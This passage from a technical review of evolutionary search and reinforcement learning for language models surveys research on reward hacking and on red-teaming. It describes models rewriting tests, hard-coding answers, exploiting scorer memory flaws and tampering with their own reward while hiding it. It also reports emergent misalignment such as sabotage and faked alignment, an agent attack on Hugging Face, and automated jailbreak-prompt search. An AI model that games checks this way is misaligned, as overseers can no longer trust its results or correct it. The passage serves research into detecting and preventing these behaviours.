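With a target of zero, a drop from 10 to 8 and a drop from 0.10 to 0.08 both give 0.2, so small gains late in a search still count. When a running average of $R_t$ falls below a threshold, the system either returns to an earlier state and discards the recent history, or takes material from another island. Older systems replace weak islands at fixed times, whether or not those islands have stopped improving. Yan and colleagues report better results than earlier systems achieved on oscillator equations and two kinds of code optimisation.

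Crowding can persist even when an archive seems varied, because two programs may look different and still use the same idea. *SEAEVO* (Luo, Huang and colleagues, 2026) has the model describe each program's strategy in words, then groups programs with similar descriptions. The next prompt contains one strategy from the parent's own group and one from another group, preferably strategies that solve cases where the parent failed. Every ten generations, the model also lists which groups have stopped improving and which have had little attention. Adding these steps to existing search systems improved results by an average of 20.6% on four computer-systems tasks. Each setting had only three runs, which is few for a process whose results vary so much.

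Leleu and colleagues use failures in another way. They label the ideas in each program and choose parents by how much more common those ideas are among good programs than among bad ones:

$$w(b) = \frac{p(b \mid \text{good})}{p(b \mid \text{bad})}$$

Here $b$ is the set of ideas in a program. If ideas are treated separately, one found in 40% of good programs and 10% of bad ones makes a parent program four times as likely to be chosen, while one found in 2% of good programs and 40% of bad ones makes it one-twentieth as likely. Most of the improvement came from learning which ideas to avoid. GRPO gets a similar benefit from comparing successful rollouts with failed ones.

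Even with a better-managed archive, the search still needs a score that rises gradually. Romera-Paredes and colleagues say that FunSearch works best when the score measures improvement in fine steps, which rules out tasks such as proving a theorem, where an attempt is either right or wrong. Georgiev and colleagues tried AlphaEvolve on 67 problems and found it strong where the solution was a combination of standard ideas that nobody had taken the time to find. They think it is probably the wrong tool for problems that require a deep new insight.

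### Searching over weights

The population can also consist of model weights. An evolution strategy makes $N$ copies of a model, adds different random noise to the weights of each, scores the copies and moves the original weights towards the noise that did well:

$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t + \frac{\alpha}{N\sigma}\sum_{i=1}^{N} A_i\,\varepsilon_i$$

The vector $\varepsilon_i$ holds one random number for each weight. $\sigma$ sets the amount of noise, and $\alpha$ sets the step size. $A_i$ is the copy's advantage over the rest of the population, calculated as in GRPO. Suppose two copies receive opposite noise, $\varepsilon$ and $-\varepsilon$, and score 0.6 and 0.4. Their advantages are +1 and −1, so both terms move the weights in the direction of $\varepsilon$.

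RL on language models usually gets its variation from randomly sampling tokens. An evolution strategy instead makes random changes to the weights of copies of the model, so each copy can write its most likely answer. The method needs no gradients, which saves memory. Like GRPO, though, it learns nothing from a round in which every copy fails.

Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, applied this to all the weights of models with up to 8 billion parameters, using only 30 noisy copies per update. On the number puzzle Countdown, they reported higher accuracy than GRPO and the older RL algorithm PPO for every model they tested. This is surprising because 30 random directions cover very little of a space with billions of dimensions. If the score changed linearly with the weights, the update for a 7-billion-parameter model would be almost at right angles to the direction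 of fastest improvement, with a cosine of about 0.00007. Such an update can only work if most of the movement in other directions does little harm to performance on the task.

Evolution strategies may harm a model's other abilities. Abdi, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs*, found that evolution strategies nearly matched GRPO on mathematics and reasoning with similar computation, but moved the weights much further and made the models lose more of their earlier skills. The two comparisons used different tasks and settings, so neither shows that one method is better in general. Both mainly measure accuracy, so they also don't show whether evolution strategies solve problems that the base model couldn't solve even in many attempts.

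In *Neural Thickets*, Gan and Isola (2026) offer a possible explanation for why small populations succeed. They added random noise to pretrained weights and found that, in large and well-trained models, many of the noisy copies were better than the original at some task. In small models, such improvements were very rare. They also tested a method without repeated updates, which draws many noisy copies, keeps those that score best on the task and combines their answers by vote. For large models, this was competitive with PPO, GRPO and evolution strategies, although voting requires more computation per answer.

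When a single round of random changes matches RL on a benchmark, that benchmark can't have required accumulating many new steps. This supports the view that much of what RL adds on common benchmarks lies close to the pretrained model. It is little evidence about tasks on which all the nearby models fail, because the method would have nothing to select.

### Training the model while it searches

FunSearch and AlphaEvolve do not update their language models' weights while working on a problem. ThetaEvolve (Wang et al., 2025) adds RL to an AlphaEvolve-style loop. The model receives a program from the archive, writes a new version, and earns a reward based on that version's score. The archive then supplies better starting points, and training makes the model better at improving them.

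With an 8-billion-parameter model, ThetaEvolve reached new best results on two problems from the AlphaEvolve paper, one about packing circles into a square and one about an inequality for functions. Across two models and four problems, search with RL did better than search with fixed weights. The trained models also made faster progress on problems they hadn't trained on, so they had learned something general about improving programs, which a larger archive for one problem wouldn't provide.

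Yuksekgonul and colleagues (2026) argue in *Learning to Discover at Test Time* that ordinary RL has the wrong objective for search, because it maximises the average reward when a search needs only one excellent result. Suppose one policy always scores 0.8, while another scores 0.95 on 1% of attempts and zero on the rest. The first has a much higher average, but in 500 attempts the second has a 99% chance of scoring 0.95 at least once.

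Their method, TTT-Discover, therefore maximises

$$J_\beta = \log \mathbb{E}\left[e^{\beta R}\right]$$

where $R$ is the reward. In the gradient, each attempt receives a weight proportional to $e^{\beta R}$. With $\beta = 10$, an attempt that scores 0.9 counts about 20 times as much as one that scores 0.6. TTT-Discover also reuses promising earlier solutions as starting points. With an open model, gpt-oss-120b, it set new records on a problem by Paul Erdős about overlapping sets and in a contest for fast graphics-processor code. Because it trains separately for each problem, the result is a good solution rather than a generally better model.

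Similar results sometimes need no training. In *New Bounds for Zarankiewicz Numbers via Reinforced LLM Evolutionary Search*, Bhan, Raghuraman and colleagues (2026) tried to put as many ones as possible into a grid of zeros and ones so that no three rows and three columns meet only in ones. They used OpenEvolve with models whose weights stayed fixed, and they contrast this with TTT-Discover. Despite the word "reinforced" in the title, the reward only guided the selection of programs.

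For 11 rows and 21 columns, the search found a valid grid with 116 ones, which matched a known upper limit and so settled the exact maximum. There are 219,450 ways to choose the rows and columns, and by the researchers' formula, a random grid with as many ones would break the rule about 450 times. Each program produced two grids. The second could break the rule, and it earned more credit the fewer violations it had. This credit was at most half a point, so it mainly separated programs whose valid grids had the same number of ones.

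The search settled three exact values and gave lower limits for 41 other sizes, at a cost of $15 to $30 per size. The exact values are the stronger result, because Bhan and colleagues knew of no earlier lower limits to compare with the other 41. The search reached the known answer for only four of seven sizes that mathematicians had already solved, so some of the new limits may also be below the true values. The study didn't run the search with a trained model on the same budget, so it doesn't show whether training helps here.

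### When the search exploits its evaluator

Selection favours any program that scores well, including one that exploits a mistake in the scoring code. In February 2025 the Tokyo company Sakana AI announced the AI CUDA Engineer, which used language models and evolutionary search to write fast code for graphics processors. Sakana reported speed-ups of 10 to 100 times over standard code. Users soon found that some results were wrong, and Sakana acknowledged that the system had found a memory flaw in the evaluation code that let programs bypass the correctness check.

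A flaw of this kind takes very little code to exploit. If an evaluator computes the right answer first and leaves it in memory, a program that does no work may be able to return the contents of that memory, pass the check and appear extremely fast. A language model doesn't have to plan this, because one faulty program that happens to benefit from the flaw will get a very high score, and the search will then use it as a parent.

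Georgiev and colleagues saw what they call a "cheating phenomenon" in AlphaEvolve. Some problems required a function to be positive everywhere, but a computer can test only a limited number of points. A function that is positive at every tested point but negative in between may score better than any valid one. In other cases, AlphaEvolve exploited unreliable answers from cheap language models in the set-up.

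A scorer with no bugs can still mislead a search if it covers too little of the real task. In one of Smith's runs, scores kept improving on the 15 synthetic datasets that guided the search, but scores on real genomic data rose from 0.816 to 0.844 and then fell to 0.699. Choosing the best of many independent programs by synthetic score had a similar effect, so the problem can arise without repeated refinement. Smith also found that two runs had read his project's leaderboard through a temporary leak and submitted copies of an earlier winning program. He removed all 36 runs from the affected period before the analysis.

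Exact checks prevent some of these failures. Bhan and colleagues penalised any first grid with even one violation. In the work on the matrix multiplication exponent, a separate program converted the final solution to fractions and recalculated the result without rounding errors. For fast code or DNA analysis, no test can cover every input, so a test not used in the search is the better safeguard. If the weights stayed fixed, users can also delete the programs that exploited the scorer and start again with a corrected one, whereas RL on the same flawed score could leave the exploit in the model.

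## Whether training discovers reward hacking and other harmful behaviour

Reward hacking means exploiting a flaw in the scoring to gain reward without doing the intended task. Because RL changes the model's weights, an exploit it reinforces may reappear in tasks unrelated to the original flaw.

Harmful behaviour can enter a model through RL in three ways. The model may find a rewarded exploit on its own, and the reward then makes the exploit common. The exploit may already be in earlier training data or the prompt, so that RL only amplifies it. Or the model may acquire a trait that was never rewarded, because the same weights also produce behaviour that was. Developers need to know which of these happened because cleaning the training data keeps a model from copying exploits but doesn't stop it from finding them itself.

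### Exploits that RL finds unaided

*Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) turns the number puzzle Countdown into a task that makes cheating easy to measure. The model receives one file with the numbers and the target and another with the test that checks its answer, and it can rewrite both. Training rewards the model when the test passes. A second check, not used in training, compares the model's answer with the original problem. A rollout that passes the test but fails the second check counts as a hack.

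The researchers trained eight publicly available models on the task with GRPO. Only two, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, learned to hack. The other six got better at solving the puzzle, although hacking would have earned the same reward with only a line or two of code.

This may be because a model that already solves some of the puzzles gets most of its reward from honest solutions, which can make a rare exploit even rarer, just as the rarely used hammer came to be used even less in the key-and-hammer puzzles. The experiment doesn't prove that the six models could never have found the exploit. Each run lasted several hundred updates, and a hacking rate that looks like zero on a graph may be one in 1,000 or one in a million.

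Larger models in more varied environments may find exploits more easily. In *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, Yudelson and Ivanov trained two large open models, GPT-OSS-120b and Kimi K2.5, on a mixture of programming environments with many different flaws. Both models found exploits easily, though they weren't told that the flaws existed. In one environment, the researchers had tried to ensure that no single trick would work on every problem, but both models found one that did. They replaced the programs that ran the tests with dummies that always reported success. In a different environment, Kimi never found the exploit. The researchers also used a curriculum to encourage exploration, so the models may have learned easy exploits first and built on them, much as other models learned to chain legitimate skills.

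### Exploits supplied in advance

Several of the resistant models in Countdown-Code began to hack after a small change in their earlier training. For that training, Khalifa and colleagues collected about 16,000 solutions from OpenAI's o4-mini, which occasionally cheated when it couldn't find an honest answer. Following common practice, they kept all 15,599 solutions that passed the test. About 1.2% of these, or some 190, were hacks.

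After five passes of supervised training on this set, the models hardly ever hacked. Several of them learned to do so within 100 updates of RL. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B ended with hacking rates above 96%, while Llama3.2-3B and Qwen3-4B stayed below 20% and Llama3.1-8B stayed near zero. Someone who saw only the RL stage of the Qwen runs could easily have concluded that RL had discovered the hacking.

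A control experiment showed that the hacks in the supervised data caused the effect, at least in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. When the researchers removed every hack from that data and repeated the RL, hacking stayed near zero and the model solved about 78% of the puzzles legitimately.

The 190 examples may have mattered so much because they made hacks more frequent during RL. If a model copied the proportions of its data, it would hack in 1.2% of rollouts, and about 18% of groups of 16 would contain a hack. At a rate of 1 in 10,000 rollouts, only 0.16% of groups would. Seeding could therefore give RL about 110 times as many groups with a hack to learn from. The examples may also have taught the models when to cheat. Because o4-mini cheated on puzzles it couldn't solve, a model that copied it would hack mostly where honest attempts fail, and in such a group the hack gets the largest advantage.

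To test the effect of the proportion of hacks, Khalifa and colleagues prepared sets of 2,000 examples containing 5, 10 or 20% hacks. In all three small models they tried, hacking rose most slowly after the 5% set. Llama3.2-3B eventually reached a hacking rate of about 80% with every set. Qwen2.5-3B levelled off at 19% and Qwen2.5-Coder-3B at 40% with the 5% set, while both reached between 45 and 52% with the 10% and 20% sets.

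Khalifa and colleagues conclude that the proportion of hacks matters, rather than their number, because the size of the set stayed the same. But at a fixed size, doubling the proportion also doubles the number, so this experiment can't separate the two. A comparison with the larger set is more informative. Llama3.2-3B stayed below 20% after training on about 190 hacks among 15,599 examples, but reached 80% after training on 100 hacks among 2,000. This suggests that the proportion matters. However, the larger set also contained many more honest solutions, which may have made the model better at the puzzle and left it with less to gain from cheating.

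Seeding may also determine which exploit a model learns. Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, which learned to hack through RL alone, left the test alone and in every hack changed the target to a number that its expression did reach. This is close to an honest attempt that misses. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which had trained on o4-mini's hacks, almost always rewrote the test to accept anything. Its hacking rate was 96% when it always chose the most likely token and 85% at a temperature of 1, while the 3-billion-parameter model's rate stayed at about 60%. The models also differ in size, so seeding is only one possible explanation.

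### When hacking takes over

When a model finds an exploit, hacking may take over early or late in the run. In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) studied this timing in 325 RL runs with Qwen3 models of 0.6 and 4 billion parameters. The models wrote programs for LeetCode problems, and the scoring had a deliberate loophole. In most runs, the prompt mentioned a testing function without showing it, and a model could earn full reward by writing its own, laxer version. In 20 runs, it could instead hard-code the answers to the examples in the prompt. The researchers define onset as the first update at which at least half of the rollouts hack.

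Deng and colleagues found that a model with a higher initial rate of reward hacking could take much longer to reach onset than one with a lower rate. Even with the same starting model, onset changed with the order of the problems, the learning rate and the number of rollouts per problem. It also differed between repeated runs with identical settings.

This is consistent with the finding that the expected number of successful groups predicts which runs take off, because that number depends on how hacks are spread across problems as well as on the average hacking rate. Suppose 1% of all rollouts hack at the start. If every problem has the same 1% rate, about 15% of groups of 16 rollouts contain a hack. If the model instead always hacks on 1% of the problems and never on the rest, only 1% of groups contain one. All 16 rollouts in those groups hack and earn the same reward, so they give GRPO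 no learning signal.

How strongly training reinforces a hack also depends on how many honest solutions are in its group. In a group of 16 where every failure scores zero, a single hack among 15 failures gets an advantage of about 3.9. If the group also contains seven correct solutions, the hack and each correct solution get an advantage of 1. If the other 15 rollouts are all correct, the hack gets an advantage of zero. Predictions of hacking should therefore count the groups in which a hack scores higher than most of the other rollouts. This would fit one result on problem order, that hacking began earlier when training started with easy problems. Deng and colleagues suggest that this order concentrates hard problems later in training, when there are few correct solutions to compete with hacks.

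The two studies also found opposite effects of group size, and the formula for the count of successful groups predicts both. In the key-and-hammer puzzles, where the total number of attempts was fixed, larger groups did worse. Deng and colleagues found that more rollouts per problem made hacking start earlier, but they usually kept 16 problems per update, so raising the number of rollouts from 16 to 64 quadrupled the attempts. For an exploit that appears in 1 in 1,000 attempts, this increases the expected number of groups containing a hack from 0.25 to 0.99 per update.

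The count leaves out what happens as training changes the model. SimHack tries to simulate this. For each problem, it stores the probability that a rollout is correct, hacks or does neither, starting from samples of the untrained policy. At each simulated update, it draws a batch of rollouts, scores them relative to their group and shifts the probabilities. If $\Delta_t$ is the change in the logits for correct answers and hacks since training began, the basic rule is

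$$\Delta_{t+1} = (1 + \eta_t A_t) \odot \Delta_t + \eta_t b_t$$

where $\eta_t$ is the learning rate and $\odot$ means multiplication entry by entry. The term $A_t$ strengthens or weakens changes that have already happened, and $b_t$ adds new ones. Both depend on the whole batch, so a hack on one problem can make hacking more likely on another. The simulator learns these effects from a few real runs.

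Deng and colleagues fitted SimHack to ten runs of the smaller model and used it to predict onset for the larger one under eight different training recipes. The predicted median onset was off by 11.3% on average. Estimates from five real runs of the same recipe were off by 23.5%, which shows how much the runs vary. One recipe, with a low learning rate, had an error of exactly zero in both averages. The researchers recorded the last update as the onset when hacking never took over, which is probably what happened in those runs. Without that recipe, the averages are about 12.9% and 26.9%.

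SimHack can predict only exploits that somebody has already defined and can detect. It also needs reference runs with the same loophole and the same pool of problems. If a behaviour never appears in the initial samples, up to 1,024 per problem, SimHack assigns it a small positive probability because the logarithm of zero is undefined. Forecasts for behaviours that seem absent therefore depend partly on this assumed probability.

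Within those limits, forecasts can help developers choose a safer training recipe. Deng and colleagues used SimHack to select four orders for the training problems. In real runs, hacking became dominant 96.6% later with these orders than with four standard ones. The delay gives developers more time to stop a run but doesn't remove the loophole.

An exploit that starts out rare can overtake a more common one if it spreads more easily. When the examples were visible, many early programs were incorrect but happened to pass them. Clear hard-coding was much rarer at first, but it came to dominate. One plausible reason is that hard-coding works on every problem, whereas a faulty method that happens to pass usually works on only one.

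### DeepSeek-V3 and R1-Zero

Experiments with deliberate loopholes don't measure how much RL has increased hacking in the models companies release. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) tested 13 models from 2024 and 2025 on multi-step tasks, such as cleaning data or searching logs. Each task has an honest solution, but the environment also allows shortcuts. In one log task, the honest solution takes about eight tool calls, but OpenAI's o3 found a file with the answers and copied them in two calls.

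Two of the models, DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1-Zero, have the same architecture and pretraining. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero with RL straight from the pretrained model, whereas V3's further training relied mainly on supervised examples. V3 used exploits in 0.6% of cases (95% confidence interval 0.1 to 2.6%), and R1-Zero in 13.9% (10.0 to 18.5%).

Chance can't explain this gap, but the comparison doesn't isolate RL. Thaman calls it observational because the two models differ in all of their training after pretraining, and V3's developers also used some RL, including GRPO. Most importantly, the comparison leaves out the pretrained model that both started from. If that model already took shortcuts in 10% of cases, most of the gap would come from V3's later training suppressing them, and RL would have added little. The breakdown by type of task also needs caution, because Thaman reports rates as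 low as 0.4%, while a single exploit in ten instances of six steps each would amount to 1.7%.

The benchmark provides better evidence about when models are more likely to take shortcuts. Thaman made harder versions of the tasks that required more honest work but offered the same shortcuts. The typical honest solution took 23 tool calls instead of 12. R1-Zero's exploit rate rose to 22.3% and V3's to 3.9%. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had used no exploits on the standard tasks, used them in 1.8% of cases. Rates also rose sharply when Thaman chained five steps together, and the fifth step is the first that agents can't check themselves.

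The same pressure should exist during training. Making a task harder reduces the number of honest successes, but it may leave a two-step shortcut as easy as before. Training on harder problems to improve a model's abilities may therefore also make reward hacking more likely. Developers can reduce the risk by protecting the scorer. Thaman's better-protected environments lowered the average exploit rate from 6.5% to 0.8% without a significant loss in task success.

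### From one exploit to others

Hacking can also spread to tasks in which it never earned a reward. After training models on the number puzzle, Khalifa and colleagues tested them on HumanEval programming problems, with some tests visible and the rest hidden. The models couldn't use the exploit they had practised, so they copied expected outputs from the visible tests into their programs. Among solutions that passed the visible tests, the share that cheated rose from 3% before any training on the puzzle to 38% afterwards for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and from 4% to 41% for Qwen2.5-Coder-7B. A language model judged which solutions cheated, and its agreement with human judges ranged from moderate to substantial.

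This kind of spread has limits. In *Investigating reward hacking*, EleutherAI fine-tuned models on some exploits and tested them on others. GPT-OSS models then used the unfamiliar exploits more often whether or not they were asked to, but Qwen models did so only when asked. Yudelson and Ivanov's models also hacked more in new environments, especially in programming, but they often stopped after trying one exploit, even when a little more exploration would have found one that worked. The researchers concluded that their models had learned a set of tricks, with only a slight drive to use them.

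*Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (Denison, MacDiarmid and colleagues, 2024) tested whether training a model on minor forms of cheating leads to a more serious one. The researchers trained a model on a curriculum that ran from flattering users to altering a checklist so that unfinished work looked complete. They then gave it access to the code that computed its own reward, a situation it had not been trained in. The model tampered with its reward in 45 of 32,768 trials, and in 7 of these it also tried to hide the change. A model trained only to be helpful never tampered with its reward in 100,000 trials.

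By the 3/n formula, the helpful model's true tampering rate was probably below 0.003%, compared with 0.14% after the curriculum. The curriculum therefore probably made tampering at least about 45 times as common, although tampering itself had earned no reward. Still, 0.14% is low, and the curriculum had rewarded behaviour increasingly similar to tampering.

### From exploits to broader misalignment

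Other studies have looked for emergent misalignment, which is harmful behaviour in unrelated situations that appears after training on something narrow. *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues, 2025) reported it in models that had learned to reward hack in Anthropic's training environments. The models cooperated with malicious users, sabotaged safety research and pretended to share their developers' aims.

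The researchers described the exploits to these models, either in the prompt or in synthetic documents (made-up articles and papers added to the training data), so the models didn't discover them unaided. According to Yudelson and Ivanov, Anthropic reportedly found it very hard to get its Claude models to find exploits without such help. The broader misalignment, however, was a side effect that training didn't reward.

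Two later studies repeated the experiment with open models. The UK AI Security Institute published one, *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (Golechha, Black and Bloom). The other, *Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026), built a smaller version of the experiment. Yudelson and Ivanov ran similar tests on their models.

| Study | Models | Source of the exploits | Broader misalignment after RL |
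|---|---|---|---|
| MacDiarmid and colleagues | Claude models | prompt or synthetic documents | strong on all tests |
| Golechha and colleagues | Olmo 3 and GPT-OSS | prompt, documents or both | inconsistent, mostly on two tests |
| Jose and Stastny | Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | prompt, in some runs also documents | clear increase |
| Yudelson and Ivanov | GPT-OSS-120b and Kimi K2.5 | found during RL | almost none |

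At least some models became more broadly misaligned in the three studies that supplied the exploits, but not in the study where models found exploits by themselves. Supervised training on misbehaviour could make both of Yudelson and Ivanov's models broadly misaligned, so lack of susceptibility doesn't explain the difference. Yudelson and Ivanov suggest that documents about reward hacking may lead a model to treat many separate tricks as a single trait, perhaps one that belongs to a malicious character. But the studies also differ in their models, environments and number of available exploits.

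The effect was uneven in Golechha and colleagues' experiments. In one test, a model working as a trading assistant could invent a rule violation to incriminate a colleague. After RL, one version of the 7-billion-parameter Olmo model did so in 65% of cases, but it gave misaligned answers in only 2.5% and 5.5% of cases on two sets of questions. Part of the misalignment may come from the documents, because training on them alone, before any RL, increased it in two of the four models.

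Jose and Stastny tested whether documents could have the opposite effect. They wrote about 56,000 documents that presented reward hacking as acceptable on the grounds that it helps developers find flaws. The model came to describe hacking more favourably, but it also learned to hack sooner and became more misaligned afterwards. Misalignment scores were 0.37 to 0.55 in runs with the documents and 0.25 to 0.36 in runs without them. However, models trained with a line in the prompt that called hacking acceptable were about as well aligned as models that had never learned to hack, even though they still learned to hack themselves. Whether hacking leads to wider misalignment therefore seems to depend on what the model associates with hacking when it earns the reward.

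None of these results shows that RL created misaligned behaviour from nothing. Jose and Stastny, for example, ran the test with the colleague 100 times per model. A starting model that never misbehaves in 100 samples could still misbehave as much as 3% of the time, so RL may have amplified existing behaviour. Settling this would require many thousands of samples from each starting model.

Two studies also reached opposite results on whether GPT-OSS-120b finds exploits. In Golechha and colleagues' experiments, the model learned to hack when the prompt described three exploits, but not when it knew about them only from synthetic documents. In Yudelson and Ivanov's environments, it found exploits without any description of them. A model's failure to discover an exploit in one environment is therefore weak evidence that it won't find one in another.

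### Which harmful behaviours are likely to arise

Training is most likely to discover harmful behaviour that is short and rewarded. Changing a target or hard-coding an answer takes one step, so the base model may do it occasionally by chance, and training rewards it each time it succeeds. An exploit that starts at 1 in 10,000 rollouts would appear about 100 times in a million, even if it never became more frequent. Discovery is likely but not certain, because honest solutions can still crowd the exploit out, as they may have done in six of the eight Countdown-Code models. The risk is greatest when the honest task is so hard that honest solutions rarely earn reward. In Jose and Stastny's environment, the tests were wrong, so honest work earned almost no reward, and the models that learned to hack did so in nearly every rollout within 24 updates.

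A long harmful plan that earns nothing until it is complete should be much harder to discover, for the same reason that a long chain of honest steps is. Seeding can make discovery easier by supplying the plan, and so can a scorer that rewards partial progress.

Ordinary training can also make long harmful plans easier, because it teaches many of the steps they require. A model that learns to find files, write scripts and recover from errors may get each step of a ten-step plan right 80% of the time. If it pursued the plan, it would then succeed in about 11% of attempts. The choice to pursue the harmful plan remains rare. Persistence is another skill that such plans use, and OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* lists among its lessons that persistence is valuable but can amplify misalignment.

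The incident behind that report involved long, coordinated misbehaviour by models in an evaluation. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 OpenAI agents that should have been isolated exchanged messages in July 2026, and some 700 joined an attack on the AI company Hugging Face. METR judged that the main aim was to understand how the evaluation's scorer worked.

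METR's main findings don't compare the models with their versions before RL, and its investigation did not cover earlier incidents from training. The findings therefore don't establish whether RL discovered this behaviour, amplified it or only provided the skills for it. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants future investigations to examine whether particular RL runs reinforced the misbehaviour.

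Harmful behaviour that never earns reward can become more common only through what it shares with rewarded behaviour. The experiments suggest that this is more likely when the two are closely similar, as with a new way to cheat on a test, than when they are very different, as with framing a colleague. The effects on very different behaviours ranged from almost none to strong, so nobody can yet predict them reliably for a new model. RL also has no direct way to remove a behaviour that depends on a situation that never occurs in training, so a model can behave well on every training task and still respond harmfully when that situation arises.

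## Searching for rare harmful behaviour before deployment

Before a model's release, testers can search for harmful behaviour that training never exposed. One way is to keep the model's weights fixed and search over its inputs. If they find a prompt that leads to harmful behaviour, the deployed model can behave the same way for anyone who sends that prompt.

Testers can also change the weights, for instance by training a copy of the model on a dangerous task. This measures what the model can do after further training. It is the right test when attackers could do the same training, as they can once a developer publishes the weights, or when testers suspect that a model has an ability it doesn't show. It is weak evidence of how the unmodified model will respond to users, because a modest amount of training can make most open models stop refusing harmful requests.

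### Training one model to find prompts for another

Red-teaming means trying to make a system misbehave. In *Eliciting Language Model Behaviors with Investigator Agents*, Li, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025) automated part of this work with an investigator model. It takes a description of a behaviour and writes a prompt intended to produce it in another model, the target. In most of the experiments, both models were versions of Llama-3.1 8B.

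Li and colleagues score a prompt $x$ by $\log p_m(y \mid x)$, the log-probability that the target $m$ gives to a chosen response $y$. If the investigator received a reward only when the target wrote the harmful text, most early attempts would receive nothing. Under the log-probability score, a prompt that raises the response's probability from $10^{-30}$ to $10^{-20}$ scores higher, even though the response would still be too rare to find by sampling. The investigator can therefore learn before its first success, but only if the tester can read the target's token probabilities.

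The training has three steps:

1. Collect ordinary prompts and the target's responses to them, then train the investigator in reverse, to predict the prompt from the response.
2. Have the investigator write several prompts for each chosen response and compare them in pairs by score. An update called direct preference optimisation (DPO) makes the better prompt of each pair more likely and the worse one less likely.
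3. Repeat step 2 with a penalty on prompts that earlier versions of the investigator would have written.

Li and colleagues tested the investigator on 50 harmful requests, with 25 attempts at each. It succeeded on 42% of the requests after the first step and 98% after the second. A language model judged whether the attempts succeeded, and Li and colleagues note that it sometimes counts a failure as a success.

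Some behaviours don't correspond to one particular text. To make the target endorse common misconceptions, for example, Li and colleagues trained one model to write a response showing the behaviour and a second to find a prompt for that response. This two-stage method succeeded on 85% of the misconceptions, but supervised training alone reached 82%, so RL added little. Optimising prompts directly for the judge's score worked much worse. The 85% figure is also generous, because in one case the prompt told a first-person story about a vampire bite, and the target's continuation was counted as a false belief about vampires.

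Prompts found on one model don't always work on others. Prompts developed against Llama-3.1 8B succeeded on 98% of the harmful requests with Llama-3.3 70B, but on only 26% with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and at most 28% with GPT-4o. The first training step used real conversations, which may include attacks that people had already devised. When Li and colleagues used synthetic conversations instead, success on the original target stayed at 100%, but it fell to zero on Claude and to at most 8% on GPT-4o. The human-written data therefore probably accounts for much of the success on these two models.

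### Why an investigator repeats one success

An investigator tends to settle on one kind of prompt, just as RL narrows a model's solutions, because whatever succeeds often at first receives most of the reinforcement. In some of Li and colleagues' runs, the investigator learned to do little except ask the target to repeat the desired text. This shows that the target can copy the text, but it doesn't show what else might lead the target to write it. For a harmless phrase such as "over the lazy dog", prompting with the first half of the familiar sentence would also have worked.

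In a test on ordinary web text, DPO reduced the entropy of the investigator's prompts from 0.90 to 0.40. The third training step counteracts this with the reward

$$r_i(x,y) = \log p_m(y \mid x) - \lambda \log p^{(i-1)}(x \mid y)$$

where $p^{(i-1)}$ is a weighted average of the investigators from earlier rounds. Li and colleagues' settings for this test give $\lambda = 0.5$. A prompt that the earlier investigators would write once in a million attempts then gets a bonus of 6.9, compared with 1.15 for one they would write once in ten. The rarer prompt can therefore win even if it makes the desired response about 300 times less likely.

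Later rounds found other strategies, such as opening with a table of facts or a passage that leads naturally into the response. With four rounds combined, entropy rose to 1.43, and the best of several prompts scored higher than the best from DPO alone. On the 50 harmful requests, the combined investigators matched DPO's 98% success rate with much more varied prompts.

The penalty depends on the probability of the exact wording, so an investigator can partly avoid it by rephrasing an old strategy. Curiosity-driven red-teaming instead adds a bonus for prompts that differ from earlier ones in wording or meaning. This helps only to the extent that the measure of meaning distinguishes new strategies from paraphrases.

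Quality-diversity search methods such as MAP-Elites maintain variety by keeping the best candidate of each kind. Rainbow Teaming applies this idea to prompts, sorting them into a grid by type of harm and style of attack. A language model varies a stored prompt, and the new version replaces the prompt in a cell if a judge finds that it produces a more harmful response. With ten types and ten styles, a thousand successful prompts that share one type and one style fill only one of 100 cells. The grid shows testers which combinations still lack a successful prompt, though a cell may be empty because the model is robust or because the search was weak. The grid also covers only the categories that somebody thought to include.

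An investigator's high success rate doesn't mean failures will be frequent in use. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) point out in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* that optimisation can find failures too rare to occur in practice, and can miss others by searching the wrong kind of input or stopping at a poor solution.

### How many failures a clean test allows

To estimate how often a model will fail, testers need trials that resemble real use. Suppose they run 10,000 such trials and see no failures. By the 3/n formula, the failure rate could still be as high as 0.03%, and at that rate 10 million uses would produce about 3,000 failures.

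A failure can be rare because the prompt is rare or because the response is. If one use in 100,000 involves a situation that always triggers the failure, 10,000 trials have a 90% chance of missing it, and 10 million uses would produce about 100 failures. The figures are the same if every prompt has a 1 in 100,000 chance of producing a harmful response. But sampling one prompt many times can reveal only rare responses, while an investigator that looks for reliable triggers is better suited to finding rare prompts.

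Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, measured how much harmful behaviour testers can miss by checking only one response per request. They sent five instruction-tuned models 313 plainly harmful requests, without using any trick to get around the safety training. The table shows the share of requests that received at least one harmful response.

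| Model | Single most likely response | 10,000 sampled responses |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

The second and third models look equally safe when tested with one response per request, but not with 10,000. Some of the increase in measured failures may come from errors by the automatic judge. A judge that wrongly flags one harmless response in 10,000 would flag at least one response to 63% of the requests even if the model never failed. When failures are this rare, people need to check the flagged responses before relying on the count.

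### Estimating a rate without waiting for failures

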